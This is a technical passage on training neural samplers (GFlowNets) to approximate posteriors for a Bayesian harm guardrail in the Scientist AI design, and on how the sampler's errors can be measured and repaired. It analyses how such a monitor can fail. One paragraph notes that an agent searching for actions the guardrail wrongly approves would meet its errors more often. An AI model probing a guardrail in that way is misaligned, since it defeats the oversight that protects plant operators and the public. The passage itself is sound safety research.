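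Neural solvers answer a query in a single pass after training. In 2024, for example, Shivvrat Arya, Tahrima Rahman and Vibhav Gogate trained networks to propose settings for marginal MAP queries on probabilistic circuits. If a neural network proposes a corner of a credal network and ordinary inference then computes the probability of harm there, the result is a certified inner approximation, however poor the proposal. If the neural network instead predicts the upper probability itself, the prediction may be too high or too low. A neural network can also help with outer approximation by choosing which credal set branch and bound should split next. A bad choice slows the search, but the bound stays valid because a sound relaxation still computes it.

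## Training a neural network to sample the posterior

If a neural network only proposes corners of a credal network, its errors have a limited effect on the result. The Bayesian approach relies more heavily on its neural network, which supplies the posterior itself, and in most cases of interest nobody can compute the exact posterior for comparison.

### Why enumeration fails

Suppose the engineers do not know which variables in the plant directly affect which others. Each theory is then a directed acyclic graph, and the number of possible graphs grows very quickly:

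| Variables | Possible graphs | Time to try them all at a million per second |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 | Less than a millisecond |
| 5 | 29,281 | 0.03 seconds |
| 10 | About 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | About 130,000 years |
| 20 | About 2.3 × 10⁷² | About 7 × 10⁵⁸ years |

For a single graph, a program can often calculate both the prior and the likelihood. If the records are complete and the engineers choose suitable priors for the entries of the probability tables, the likelihood even has a closed formula. The product of the two is the theory's score:

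R(τ) = P(τ) · P(D | τ)

To turn a theory's score into a posterior probability, the program has to divide it by the normalizing constant Z, the sum of the scores of all theories. Without Z, it can only compare theories with one another. If one graph has a score of 10⁻⁴⁰ and another has 10⁻⁴², the first is 100 times more probable, but its posterior probability could be 0.99 or one in a million, depending on how much the other graphs add to Z.

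The harm bounds in Propositions 3.3 and 4.5 only compare the posteriors of different theories, so Z cancels out. The posterior predictive and the ratio test of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas still depend on Z. But all of these calculations require the theories with high scores, so a program that cannot try every graph needs another way to find them.

### Building a theory piece by piece

A GFlowNet (short for generative flow network) builds an object in small steps. Engineers train it so that each finished object appears with probability proportional to its score, and they never have to calculate Z. Emmanuel Bengio and co-authors introduced the method in 2021 and used it to assemble molecules from building blocks. Deleu, Góis and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks*, applied it to the graphs of Bayesian networks. Their system, DAG-GFlowNet, draws a graph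 as follows:

1. Start with all the variables and no arrows.
2. Use the neural network to compute a probability for each arrow that could come next, and a probability of stopping. Arrows that are already present or would close a cycle get probability zero.
3. Draw one of these options at random. If it is an arrow, add it and go back to step 2.
4. If it is "stop", the current graph is the sample.

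Researchers call the probabilities in step 2 the forward policy. In DAG-GFlowNet, the network's input lists every ordered pair of variables and marks whether an arrow connects them, so 20 variables give 400 inputs. An ordinary transformer compares each input with every other, which would take 160,000 comparisons per layer, so Deleu and colleagues chose a variant whose computation grows only in proportion to the number of inputs. The same weights apply to every graph, so training on some graphs also improves the probabilities for similar graphs that never came up in training.

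The program can build the same graph by adding its arrows in different orders. The graph with arrows from "faulty sensor" and "obstructed valve" to "harm" can start with either arrow, and a graph with k arrows has k! possible orders. If training made the probability of each order proportional to the graph's score, the program would draw a graph with five arrows, which has 120 orders, 120 times too often compared with a graph that has one arrow.

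The backward policy corrects for this. Given a graph, it assigns each arrow a probability of having been the last one added. In the simplest version, all arrows are equally probable, so each order of adding a graph's k arrows has a backward probability of 1/k!.

### The trajectory-balance loss

Nikolay Malkin and co-authors proposed a training loss called trajectory balance in 2022. A trajectory is one complete series of steps s₀, s₁, …, sₙ from the empty graph to a finished theory τ. The loss for a trajectory is

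L = [log Z + Σ log P_F(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ) − log R(τ) − Σ log P_B(sₜ | sₜ₊₁)]²

Here P_F is the forward policy, and its sum includes the final choice to stop. P_B is the backward policy. The program now learns Z along with the network's weights, so nobody has to know the true normalizing constant beforehand. Training draws trajectories, computes their losses, and adjusts the weights and Z slightly to reduce the losses.

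If the loss is zero for every trajectory, the program samples exactly from the posterior. To see why, note that zero loss means

Z · (forward probability of the trajectory) = R(τ) · (backward probability of the trajectory)

We then add up this equation over all trajectories that end in τ. The forward probabilities add up to P_F(τ), the total probability of drawing τ. The backward probabilities add up to 1, because removing arrows one at a time always leads back to the empty graph. This gives Z · P_F(τ) = R(τ). Adding over all theories shows that Z must be the sum of all scores, so P_F(τ) = R(τ) / Z, which is the posterior.

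The two sensor theories from the beginning, again with two faults in 100 inspections, make a small example. A single step is enough to choose a theory, so each has only one trajectory and a backward probability of 1. Suppose that training starts with equal forward probabilities and a guess of 2 × 10⁻⁵ for Z:

| | Low-rate theory | High-rate theory |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 1.87 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.82 × 10⁻⁵ |
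| Forward probability at the start | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Loss at the start | 0.39 | 0.04 |
| Forward probability at zero loss | 0.69 | 0.31 |

The low-rate theory's large loss raises its forward probability. Both losses reach zero only when the forward probabilities equal the posterior and Z equals 2.69 × 10⁻⁵, the sum of the two scores.

The proof requires zero loss on *every* trajectory, and the example shows why. Suppose the program draws the high-rate theory only once in a million samples, and Z has settled at 1.87 × 10⁻⁵. The loss for the low-rate theory is practically zero. The loss for the high-rate theory is about 169, but training will hardly ever include that theory if it uses only the program's own samples. Someone who watched the loss would think training had succeeded. Even a guardrail that took the worst case over the samples would approve the action, because the samples would contain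 only the low-rate theory.

Trajectory balance helps with this problem because it allows training on trajectories from any source. Engineers can add random choices to the forward policy or start from theories they already suspect. In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues suggest giving the system every existing human scientific theory to score, so that it at least does not overlook any of those.

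DAG-GFlowNet uses a related condition called detailed balance, which applies to single steps. For a graph G and the graph G′ that has one more arrow, it requires

R(G′) · P_B(G | G′) · P_F(stop | G) = R(G) · P_F(G′ | G) · P_F(stop | G′)

This form is possible because every partly built graph is itself a complete theory with a score. With two variables, only three graphs exist. Suppose the empty graph scores 1 and the two graphs with an arrow score 6 and 3. The correct policy stops at once with probability 0.1 and adds one arrow or the other with probabilities 0.6 and 0.3. For the first arrow, the condition is 6 × 1 × 0.1 = 1 × 0.6 × 1, which holds.

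Z does not appear in this condition. Only the ratio of the two scores matters, and calculating it takes little computation because adding an arrow changes the parents of just one variable.

### Other ways to approximate a posterior

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) is the traditional way to sample from a distribution with an unknown normalizing constant. It starts with one theory, repeatedly makes small random changes, and accepts or rejects each change according to the ratio of the new score to the old one. The samples follow the right distribution if the chain runs long enough. Jain, Deleu and colleagues (2023) explain in *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* that this can take exponentially long when the modes, the regions of high probability, are small and far apart. A chain that adds and removes single arrows may have to pass through many improbable graphs to get from one good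 graph to another. A GFlowNet builds each sample from scratch, so it doesn't have to move from one good graph to the other, but training still has to discover both.

Variational inference approximates the posterior with a distribution from a family that is easy to sample from, adjusting the parameters to make the fit as close as possible. The usual measure of fit penalizes probability in the wrong places more than missing probability, so the result may cover only one of several modes. Bengio and colleagues count GFlowNets as a form of amortized variational inference, and a GFlowNet that trains only on its own samples can also miss modes. Some variational methods for graphs only discourage cycles, so they may return an invalid graph, whereas DAG-GFlowNet rules out cycles by construction.

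Neural posterior estimation draws many theories from the prior, simulates a dataset from each, and trains a network to predict the theory from the dataset. It needs a simulator but no formula for the likelihood, and the same trained network can be used on many datasets. However, training optimizes the network's average accuracy on simulated datasets, so its answer may be far from the posterior if the real records look unlike any of the simulations.

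### When training pays off

Amortization moves computation from individual queries to training. If training takes T hours, and a query takes c hours with a conventional method and q hours with the network, the network saves time overall after T / (c − q) queries. For example, if training takes 1,000 hours, MCMC takes one hour per query and the network takes one second, that threshold is about 1,000 queries. A guardrail that checks one action per second would reach it in 17 minutes. If the guardrail had to answer within a second, it could not use MCMC however few queries it made.

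In 2021, Maximilian Dax and co-authors reported that neural posterior estimation cut the analysis of a gravitational-wave event from about a day to a minute or less. At that rate, a network that took two weeks to train would save as much time as its training took after about 14 events. Each theory was a short list of numbers, such as the masses of two black holes, so the timing may not carry over to theories with a complicated structure.

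The comparison also depends on whether each query involves a new dataset or only a new action. The posterior over theories does not depend on the action an agent proposes, so an operator can run MCMC once for each dataset, store the sampled theories and reuse them for every action. For this task, a GFlowNet saves computation only if it finds the important theories faster than MCMC does. Sampling from it also takes computation, since drawing a graph with 20 arrows takes 21 passes through the network.

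The case for amortization is stronger when each action requires a new distribution. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio proposes looking for dangerous theories by sampling from the posterior over theories *given that the action causes harm*. This distribution changes with the action and context, so MCMC would have to start again each time, whereas a trained network can take both as inputs.

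Amortization saves less computation when new data arrive. DAG-GFlowNet learns the posterior for one dataset, and each additional record changes the scores it was trained to match. In the 2026 design for Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues fix the dataset at the start of each training run, so the guardrail uses a posterior that omits later observations until a subsequent run includes them.

This delay can change whether a guardrail approves an action. Suppose the engineers inspect ten more sensors after training and find two more faults. The posterior probability of the high-rate theory rises from 0.31 to 0.89, and the predictive probability of harm rises from 0.0054 to 0.01005. With a threshold of 0.01, a guardrail using the new posterior rejects the action, but one using the old posterior approves it.

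As a partial remedy that takes little computation, the operator can draw theories from the old sampler and weight each one by the probability that the theory gives to the new records. This works well in the sensor example because the old sampler draws both theories often. But if the new records favour a theory whose old posterior probability was one in a million, a sample of 1,000 theories will almost certainly not include it. Weighting cannot add a missing theory, so the network then needs more training.

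### What hardness still implies

Training takes a lot of computation in advance. Complexity theory gives strong reason to doubt that even unlimited training would make all later queries easy.

The relevant class, P/poly, contains the yes-or-no questions that circuits of polynomial size can answer, with a separate circuit for each input length. The definition puts no limit on the time needed to find the circuits. A trained neural network that computes with a fixed number of digits can be written as a circuit of similar size, so P/poly already allows for unlimited training.

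The example used to explain Dagum and Luby's theorem provides a suitable family of queries. Each query is for the probability of an event C, given that either n fair switches satisfy a list of rules or C, which is far less probable, occurred. The answer is 1 if no setting of the switches satisfies the rules, and below 0.001 if some setting does.

A network with an error below 0.49 on every query of this kind would therefore solve an NP-complete problem. If networks of polynomial size could do this for all n, NP would be contained in P/poly. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton showed in 1980 that the polynomial hierarchy, a series of increasingly hard classes above NP, would then collapse to its second level. Most complexity theorists think this collapse is very unlikely, but no one has ruled it out.

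Scientist AI's query format does not rule out such queries. In the 2026 design, the condition in a query is usually a list of requirements that must all hold, and each requirement can offer several alternatives. Adding "or C occurred" to each rule puts the queries above in this form. Bengio and colleagues limit the length of queries, and for any fixed length a large enough network exists. The argument is that the network's size probably has to grow faster than any polynomial as the limit rises.

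None of this establishes how many queries the network gets wrong, and the network might be accurate on every query that comes up in a real plant. Amortization replaces long worst-case running times with errors on some queries. An exact program runs out of time on a hard query, and the guardrail can reject the action for that reason. A neural network takes the same time on hard and easy queries and returns a number for both, and the guardrail can't tell from the number alone whether it is wrong.

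### The 2025 proposal for Scientist AI

In the version of Scientist AI that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025, the world model and the inference machine are separate networks. Each sample from the world model describes part of a causal model, including the relevant variables, the direct causal links between them and their values. The inference machine trains on data simulated from these samples and can also train on real data.

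Bengio and colleagues separate the theory of how the world works from the inference machine because the theory can be much shorter than the calculations needed to answer questions about it. The rules of Go fit on a page of code, but perfect play is infeasible to compute, and even strong play takes a large network. In the plant, a theory might be a small graph with a few probability tables, while the inference machine would have to handle every combination of sensor readings and proposed actions. Simulation can also supply as many examples as needed of events that hardly ever appear in real records, such as a faulty sensor together with an obstructed valve.

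However, the two networks depend on each other. To score a theory, the world model needs the probability of the data under that theory. A realistic theory includes many unobserved variables, so this probability is a sum over a vast number of possibilities, and the proposal is to estimate it with the inference machine. Bengio and colleagues expect these estimates to be too low for theories that require a lot of computation. Such theories would lose posterior probability to ones that are easier to approximate, much as chemists use the rules of chemistry when the equations of quantum physics become unmanageable.

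That is a sensible way to do science with limited resources, but it creates a problem for harm bounds. A theory in which harm results from many parts interacting in complicated ways may require a lot of computation, and may therefore get too low a score even though it fits the data well. Trajectory balance would not reveal this, because when the scores are wrong, zero loss on every trajectory means that the network samples exactly from the wrong distribution.

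### The Predictor and the Explainer

The 2026 design is built around a Predictor, Q, which takes two statements x and y and returns Q(y | x), an estimate of the posterior probability that y is true given x. Each statement can be in natural language, mathematics or code. The Predictor keeps no memory between queries.

The Predictor can answer a question in two ways. The quick way is a single pass through a neural network. The slower way uses a second trained model, the Explainer, to propose latent statements, which are claims about unobserved facts that would help answer the question. The Predictor gives probabilities that these statements are true, and the program samples truth values from those probabilities and averages the resulting answers.

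Suppose the query is whether raising the pressure will cause harm, and the Explainer proposes the statement "the pressure sensor is faulty". If the Predictor gives this a probability of 0.05, and gives harm a probability of 0.2 with a faulty sensor and 0.001 with a working one, the average is

0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.01095

With one latent statement, the program could add up the two cases as above. With 30 latent statements there are about a billion cases, so it has to sample, and sampling adds its own error. Even in the simple example, an average over 100 random draws would have a standard error of about 0.004, which is large compared with a threshold of 0.01. Reducing it to 0.0005 would take about 7,500 draws.

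Bengio and colleagues describe the Explainer as a way to save computation, not as an independent source of truth. It chooses which statements to consider, but all the probabilities come from the Predictor. If the Predictor is wrong about faulty sensors, averaging more samples makes the estimate more precise but does not correct the error.

The Explainer is also used in training. Most of the training data are things people have said or written, which may be false. The design therefore stores a line in a maintenance log as "the technician wrote that the valve passed its test", and requires the Explainer to include "the valve passed its test" among the latent statements. The Predictor then has to learn a probability for the fact itself as well as for the report. Bengio and colleagues list the requirements for this conversion, called contextualization, but do not provide an algorithm.

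The design also lets whoever builds the system choose any loss function that is zero for the exact posterior and positive for everything else. A GFlowNet loss is one candidate for training the Explainer.

### Does more computation lead to the posterior?

The main attraction of this approach is that its errors should shrink as computing power grows. Ordinary training fits a network to a fixed set of examples, so the amount of data limits its accuracy. Here the target is the posterior, which the prior and the data already collected fully determine. Bengio argues in his essay that a larger network and longer training can bring the approximation as close to this target as desired, without any new observations. The 2025 proposal repeats the claim and concludes that only computation limits the improvement.

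The proof for trajectory balance supports part of this, since zero loss everywhere does give the exact posterior. Getting there depends on several conditions:

- The network has to be large enough to represent the posterior. For hard queries, the required size may be astronomical.
- Training has to find the optimum. That only one distribution has zero loss does not prevent training from getting stuck at a distribution with a small positive loss.
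- The trajectories or queries used in training have to cover all those that matter, including theories that the network currently considers improbable.
- The scores have to be correct, or their errors have to shrink too as computation grows.
- The query has to have a definite answer. If the posterior gives the condition x a probability of zero, the probability of y given x is undefined.

Bengio and colleagues assume that the Predictor in the 2026 design converges, meaning that as training continues, the share of queries in actual use with an error above some shrinking limit goes to zero. They give no rate of convergence, and they acknowledge that after any finite amount of training, the Predictor may be overconfident on rare queries.

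Even rare errors will occur if there are enough queries. If the network's answer is badly wrong for one query in 10,000, an agent that takes 10,000 actions will encounter one such error on average, even if it isn't looking for one. An agent that searches for actions the guardrail wrongly approves will encounter errors more often, because it changes which queries arise. The assumption that errors are rare applies to the queries that arise in use, so a test on ordinary queries would not show whether it holds for such an agent.

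### Implementations by late 2026

No trained Predictor of this kind seems to have appeared by late 2026. In November 2026, LawZero's research page listed three papers, none of which presents a working Predictor: the 2025 proposal, a non-technical overview of Scientist AI, and a study of whether language models can detect disturbances to their internal activations. The list is only moderate evidence because it leaves out the 2026 design paper. That paper reports no experiments with a trained system and does not estimate the compute needed for training or queries.

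The design calls for training the Predictor from scratch instead of starting from an existing language model. Bengio and colleagues suggest an intermediate step of fine-tuning such a model on contextualized data with the new objective, which they say could provide evidence about the approach's safety and accuracy.

Existing amortized posteriors over structured theories are small by comparison. Graph samplers like DAG-GFlowNet work with tens of variables. The number of possible theories is already enormous at that size, but each theory is short. For example, 380 yes-or-no entries, one for each possible arrow, describe a graph on 20 variables. In 2024, Edward Hu and co-authors used a GFlowNet objective to fine-tune a language model with six billion parameters, so the method works on networks of that size. However, the model sampled short pieces of text, such as a few steps of reasoning from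 a question to its answer.

Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that researchers had tried these methods only on theories from particular domains, with descriptions short enough that a network much smaller than those of leading AI systems could generate them. They left open how to scale the methods up. A theory of a whole chemical plant, including its operators and an AI agent that acts on it, would be much longer than any theory in these experiments.

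## Measuring how far the sampler is from the true posterior

In practice, a trained network never reaches zero loss on every trajectory, so it samples from a distribution q that differs from the posterior. A standard measure of this difference is the total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. Here it equals half the sum of |q(τ | D) − P(τ | D)| over all theories τ. If a sampler draws the low-rate sensor theory with probability 0.75 and the high-rate theory with probability 0.25, while their posterior probabilities are 0.69 and 0.31, the distance is 0.06.

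Engineers can compute this number only for small problems, because it requires the exact posterior. For larger problems, they rely on indirect evidence, starting with the training loss.

### Sources of error and the training loss

| Source of error | Typical sign | Visible in the training loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Network too small or badly structured | Loss levels off above zero | Yes, though it can look like slow training |
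| Incomplete training | Loss is still falling | Yes, for theories that training covers |
| Theories never drawn in training | Absent from the samples | No |
| One network shared by many queries | Extra training on one query improves its answer | Only as part of an average |
| Queries unlike those in training | Errors in use | No |

In *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?*, da Silva, Alves and colleagues (2025) describe a case where more training cannot help. They trained a graph neural network to add one of two edges to a graph of eight nodes with three edges each. A standard graph neural network computes the same description for every node of such a graph, so it must give both edges the same probability. The two resulting graphs had scores of 0.1 and 0.9, but the network gave each a probability of 0.5, and its error stayed at 0.4 throughout training. By my calculation, the average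 trajectory-balance loss of this policy cannot fall below about 1.2. DAG-GFlowNet labels each variable, so this limitation should not affect it.

*Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the general version of this problem. It splits the violation of the balance conditions into a part that small changes in the network's weights could remove and a residual that they could not. The residual does not affect the gradient, which determines how training adjusts the weights, so training can converge while the residual is still large. The residual is zero if the model stores a separate adjustable number for every quantity, but nobody can do that for 4 × 10¹⁸ graphs.

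Incomplete training becomes more of a problem as data accumulate. Deleu and colleagues found DAG-GFlowNet harder to fit on larger datasets, because adding one arrow can then change a graph's score enormously. In the sensor example, the low-rate theory's score is 2.3 times the high-rate theory's after two faults in 100 inspections, but more than 10³⁵ times after 200 faults in 10,000 inspections. The network has to reproduce ratios of this size. With 50 variables, DAG-GFlowNet's results also varied more between datasets, which Deleu and colleagues attribute partly to underfitting.

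The same violation can cause more error at an early step than at a late one. Suppose construction starts with a choice among ten equally good branches, and the sampler sends one of them extra flow equal to a tenth of the correct total. Da Silva and colleagues prove bounds for such trees that put the total variation distance between 0.082 and 0.091. An error at the last step affects only the few theories still reachable. Da Silva and colleagues therefore tried a detailed-balance loss that gives less weight to steps from which many theories are still reachable, so that no single step dominates training. It converged faster than the ordinary version on two of four benchmarks and about as fast on the other two.

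### When a small loss is misleading

In the earlier example of a sampler that draws the high-rate theory once in a million samples, the average loss is about 0.00017 and the total variation distance is about 0.31. Hu and colleagues prove a theorem that explains how the two can differ so much. For trajectory balance, combining it with Pinsker's inequality, a standard result about distances between distributions, gives

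total variation distance ≤ ½ · √(C · average loss)

Each trajectory has a share of the total disagreement between the sampler and the target, and a share of the training samples. The coverage factor C is the largest ratio of the first share to the second. If the two shares are equal for every trajectory, C is 1 and an average loss of 0.0001 guarantees a distance of at most 0.005. In the sensor example, the high-rate theory accounts for half the disagreement but only a millionth of the training samples, so C is 500,000 and the bound is 4.6, which is vacuous. If training leaves out a trajectory on which the sampler and the target disagree, C is infinite.

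C depends on the unknown posterior, so engineers can't calculate it for a real problem. *Stable GFlowNets with Probabilistic Guarantees* (Lei, Shreekumar and colleagues, 2026) derives a different kind of guarantee, which needs a limit on the violation that holds everywhere. Checking a sample of trajectories cannot establish such a limit.

A sampler can also learn the wrong distribution when its training covers most theories. *Generalization and Distributed Learning of GFlowNets* (da Silva, Souza and colleagues, 2025) trained a sampler to build sets by adding one item at a time. Each item had a hidden value, and a set's score depended on the sum of its items' values. The training samples never included item 1. In one test, sets without item 1 made up 90.6% of all possible sets, yet the sampler failed to learn the right distribution. Another sampler succeeded because it could choose any item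 and sometimes chose at random. The failure is unsurprising, because the training samples contained no information about item 1's value. In a plant, item 1 could be a causal link that occurs only in dangerous theories.

Neural networks can sometimes fill such gaps by generalizing. *Investigating Generalization Behaviours of Generative Flow Networks* (2024) reports that GFlowNets tend to generalize on problems with learnable structure, but notes that its test problems may be far from the structure of the real world. Generalization helps if a missing theory resembles others the network has seen. I would not rely on it for a theory that matters because it predicts something unusual.

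### One network for many queries

DAG-GFlowNet learns the posterior for a single dataset, while the Predictor in the 2026 Scientist AI design has to answer every query with the same weights. Having a shared network choose the distribution for each query adds an error called the amortization gap. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) divides the total error for a query into this gap and the approximation gap, which remains even if engineers choose the best distribution in the available family for that query alone.

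Measurements on image models suggest that the amortization gap is often the larger of the two gaps. In *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (2018), the gaps were about equal for handwritten digits, but the amortization gap was much larger for colour photographs. A larger network reduced the amortization gap. However, *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues that too flexible a network can overfit its training examples and do worse on new ones. *Amortized Variational Inference* (2023) proves that for some models, even an arbitrarily expressive network cannot close the gap. These results concern simpler distributions than posteriors over causal theories, so the gap sizes may differ for those posteriors.

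Engineers can look for this error by training a copy of the network further on a single query and measuring how much the answer changes. A large change means the shared network had not found the best answer available to it. A small change is weaker evidence, since the extra training may miss the same theories.

The sampler's accuracy is harder to check on queries unlike those in training. Suppose a network trained on simulated inspections with at most ten faults per hundred receives a real record with forty. It will return a posterior, but its training loss never measured accuracy on such records. Comparing each new record with the simulated ones can catch an obvious mismatch like this, but a comparison that considers only the number of faults may miss subtler differences, such as faults that always occur in pairs.

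### Tests against exact posteriors

The most direct test compares the sampler's output with the exact posterior on a problem small enough to enumerate every graph. Deleu and colleagues generated 100 observations from a random network of five variables, calculated the exact posterior over all 29,281 possible graphs, and trained DAG-GFlowNet on the same data. They repeated this for 20 networks. For each pair of variables, they compared the exact and estimated probabilities of three features: a direct arrow, a directed path, and one variable being in the other's Markov blanket (the variables that, once known, make all the others irrelevant for predicting it). The exact and estimated probabilities correlated strongly. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) describes the same kind of test. In 2023, Deleu and co-authors extended the method to sample numerical parameters along with the graph, and again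 checked it against exact posteriors on five variables.

These results are good evidence that the method can learn a posterior over graphs. However, a sampler can agree with the posterior on features and still be far from it in total variation distance. Suppose the posterior gives probability 0.5 to a graph with two arrows and 0.5 to a graph with neither. A sampler that includes each arrow independently with probability 0.5 gets both arrow probabilities right. But half the time it draws a graph with exactly one arrow, which the posterior rules out, and the total variation distance is 0.5. A theory with posterior probability 10⁻⁶ would also have no visible effect on a correlation between features.

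For somewhat larger problems, exact methods can compute the probability of each arrow without listing all the graphs. Deleu and colleagues compared samplers with exact probabilities on 5,400 observations of 11 proteins in human cells. They scored each method by how well its arrow probabilities separated the arrows in a reference graph from the rest, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The exact posterior scored 0.816, the neural sampler DAG-GFlowNet 0.700 and a Markov chain 0.665. These scores measure agreement with the reference graph, which may itself be wrong, so they only indirectly indicate how far each sampler is from the posterior.

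### Calibration and coverage

When nobody can compute the posterior, engineers can still test the network with simulations. They draw a theory from the prior, simulate data from it, give the data to the network, and compare the network's answer with the theory they drew. Simulation-based calibration, which Sean Talts and co-authors proposed in 2018, makes this comparison with ranks. For each simulated record of inspections, the engineers draw 99 fault rates from the network's posterior and count how many are below the true rate. If the network's posteriors are exact, every count from 0 to 99 is equally probable. Too many counts near 0 and 99 mean that the network's distributions are too narrow. For graphs, the engineers can rank a number computed from each theory, such as the probability of harm it predicts.

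Expected coverage is a related test. A 95% credible region is the smallest region to which the network assigns a total probability of 0.95. If the posteriors are exact, these regions contain the true parameters in 95% of simulations. Lower coverage means the network is overconfident.

Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (*A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, 2021) measured coverage on seven problems, including an epidemic, a predator–prey population and colliding black holes. They tested neural and non-neural methods with training budgets from 1,024 to 131,072 simulations. They used at least 5,000 new simulations per test for amortized methods, but had to repeat the whole procedure on 300 simulated datasets for methods that approximate one posterior at a time. Every method was overconfident on at least one problem. Overconfidence tended to be worse with small budgets, but large budgets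 did not guarantee adequate coverage.

Amortized methods were generally less overconfident, and they are much easier to test. Evaluating one on the common benchmarks took about 200 days of processor time, compared with about 2,800 for a method that starts over for each dataset. DAG-GFlowNet is also hard to test, because a coverage test would require training a new sampler on every simulated dataset. Even then, the test would assess the training procedure, not the particular sampler in the guardrail.

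A network can have good average coverage and still be dangerously wrong on some datasets. If its 95% regions contain the truth in 96% of simulations on the ordinary 99% of datasets and in none on the other 1%, its overall coverage is still 95.04%. Hermans and colleagues note that expected coverage guarantees nothing about any single posterior. A network that ignores the data and always returns the prior also passes both coverage tests and simulation-based calibration, so a separate measure is needed of how much the network has learned. Both kinds of test also assume that the simulator represents reality correctly.

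The direction of the error also matters. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026), which revisits the coverage study, argues that exact posteriors are unattainable but that avoiding overconfidence is realistic. An underconfident posterior does less damage to scientific reasoning than an overconfident one because it keeps implausible theories instead of excluding plausible ones. For amortized methods, engineers can correct overconfidence after training, though again only on average. If the network's 99% regions contain the true value in 95% of simulations, engineers can use them as 95% regions.

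### Importance weights and subsets of theories

A GFlowNet allows a test that needs neither the posterior nor simulated data. For any given theory, a program can compute the score R(τ) and the probability q(τ) with which the sampler draws it. If a graph has few arrows, the program adds up the probabilities of all the orders in which it could have added them. Otherwise, it estimates the sum from a random sample of orders. The ratio

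w(τ) = R(τ) / q(τ)

is the theory's importance weight. If the sampler is exact, every theory has the same weight. The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², estimates how many independent draws from the posterior the sample is worth. Suppose the sampler draws the low-rate sensor theory 90% of the time and the high-rate theory 10% of the time. The high-rate theory's weight is then about four times as large, and 1,000 samples are worth about 680.

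Suppose again that the sampler draws the high-rate theory once in a million samples. A set of 1,000 samples will almost certainly contain only the low-rate theory, so all the weights will be equal and the effective sample size will be 1,000, the maximum. A low effective sample size is a reliable warning, but a high one can mean either that the sampler is accurate or that it has missed the same theories every time.

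da Silva and colleagues propose a check on subsets, which they call flow consistency in sub-graphs. It takes a batch of theories, rescales their scores to add up to 1, does the same with the sampler's probabilities, and computes the total variation distance between the two. Averaging over many batches gives the final value. The rescaling removes the normalizing constant Z. In tests on sets and sequences, this value ranked samplers almost exactly as the true total variation distance did, with rank correlations of 0.99 and 0.90, and took up to a thousand times less computation.

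If every possible subset has a chance of selection, the average is zero only for an exact sampler. However, the implementation takes its subsets from batches of sampled trajectories, so a theory that never appears in a batch does not affect the result. Engineers can add missing theories from expert proposals, Markov chain runs, accident reports or other sources. In the last example, a subset of just the two sensor theories would reveal the error, because their rescaled scores are 0.69 and 0.31 while the sampler's probabilities are close to 1 and 0. Adding theories works only for those that someone has thought of or found by another method.

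Some popular measures are much worse. One, called accuracy, divides the samples' average score by the average an exact sampler would achieve, and caps the result at 100%. When da Silva and colleagues applied it to two altered GFlowNets that provably sample from the wrong distribution, both got 100%. An ordinary GFlowNet that had learned the target well got 93.7% on one task and 81.4% on another. Any sampler that draws high-scoring theories too often does well on this measure, including one that always returns the most probable theory. Counting the high-scoring theories found during training was misleading in the same way.

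### How many samples a rare theory needs

The chance that n independent samples all miss a theory of probability p is (1 − p)ⁿ. For this to be at most 0.05, n must be at least about ln(20) / p, or 3/p:

| Probability of drawing the theory | Samples needed to see it at least once with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | About 300 |
| 10⁻⁴ | About 30,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | About 3 million |
| 4.8 × 10⁻⁸ | About 63 million |

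The last row matters for a harm bound because Proposition 4.5 may require including theories with posteriors that small, for instance when the true theory has a prior of 2⁻²⁰ and δ is 0.05. At 1,000 graphs per second, drawing 63 million takes about 17 hours. If 1,000 theories have this probability and the engineers need to find all of them, they need about 208 million samples. These figures assume an exact sampler. A sampler that draws the theory at a tenth of the correct rate needs ten times as many samples.

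A sampler that omits such a theory can still be within a total variation distance of 4.8 × 10⁻⁸ of the posterior, so it can pass every test of average accuracy described above. The same arithmetic limits coverage tests. If a region contains the truth in all of 5,000 simulations, the engineers can conclude with 95% confidence only that the region misses the truth less than about 0.06% of the time.

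### Repairing a sampler

The importance weights can correct a sampler as well as test it. Weighting the samples in the 90% and 10% example gives the sensor theories their correct shares of 0.69 and 0.31. This requires one score and one sampler probability per theory, plus extra samples to make up for the lower effective sample size. Weighting cannot restore theories that are missing from the samples.

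Markov chain refinement uses the network's samples as proposals. The chain moves from theory τ to a proposed theory τ′ with probability min(1, w(τ′) / w(τ)). It converges to the posterior only if the network can propose every theory, and it may need a very long run. With the sampler that draws the high-rate theory once in a million times, the chain takes a million steps on average to move to that theory, then stays there for about 440,000 steps.

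A chain can also start from the network's samples and change one arrow at a time, but it has the usual difficulty reaching theories far from where it starts. *Amortized Variational Inference* mentions a similar compromise, where a network gives a quick first answer and a conventional method then improves it for the specific query. Any such refinement loses some of the speed that amortization is meant to provide.

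Ensembles combine several separately trained networks. Hermans and colleagues averaged the posteriors of five networks, and the average consistently had higher coverage than a typical single network, though it could still be overconfident. Training each network on a different random resample of the data was less reliable. Five networks take five times the computation of one. The benefit for rare theories depends on whether the networks miss different ones. If each had an independent 20% chance of missing a theory, all five would miss it only 0.03% of the time. But networks with the same design and training method probably miss many of the same theories, so the real chance could be much closer to 20%.

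Tempered sampling draws rare theories more often by training on a power of the score, such as its square root, and correcting with importance weights afterwards. Suppose one theory has nearly all the posterior probability and another has 4.8 × 10⁻⁸. With the square root, the sampler draws the rare theory with probability 0.00022, so finding it takes about 14,000 samples instead of 63 million. But if a million theories are equally rare, the sampler draws each with a probability of only about 10⁻⁶. Finding a particular one then takes about 3 million samples, and in a space of 10¹⁸ graphs, most samples could be useless.

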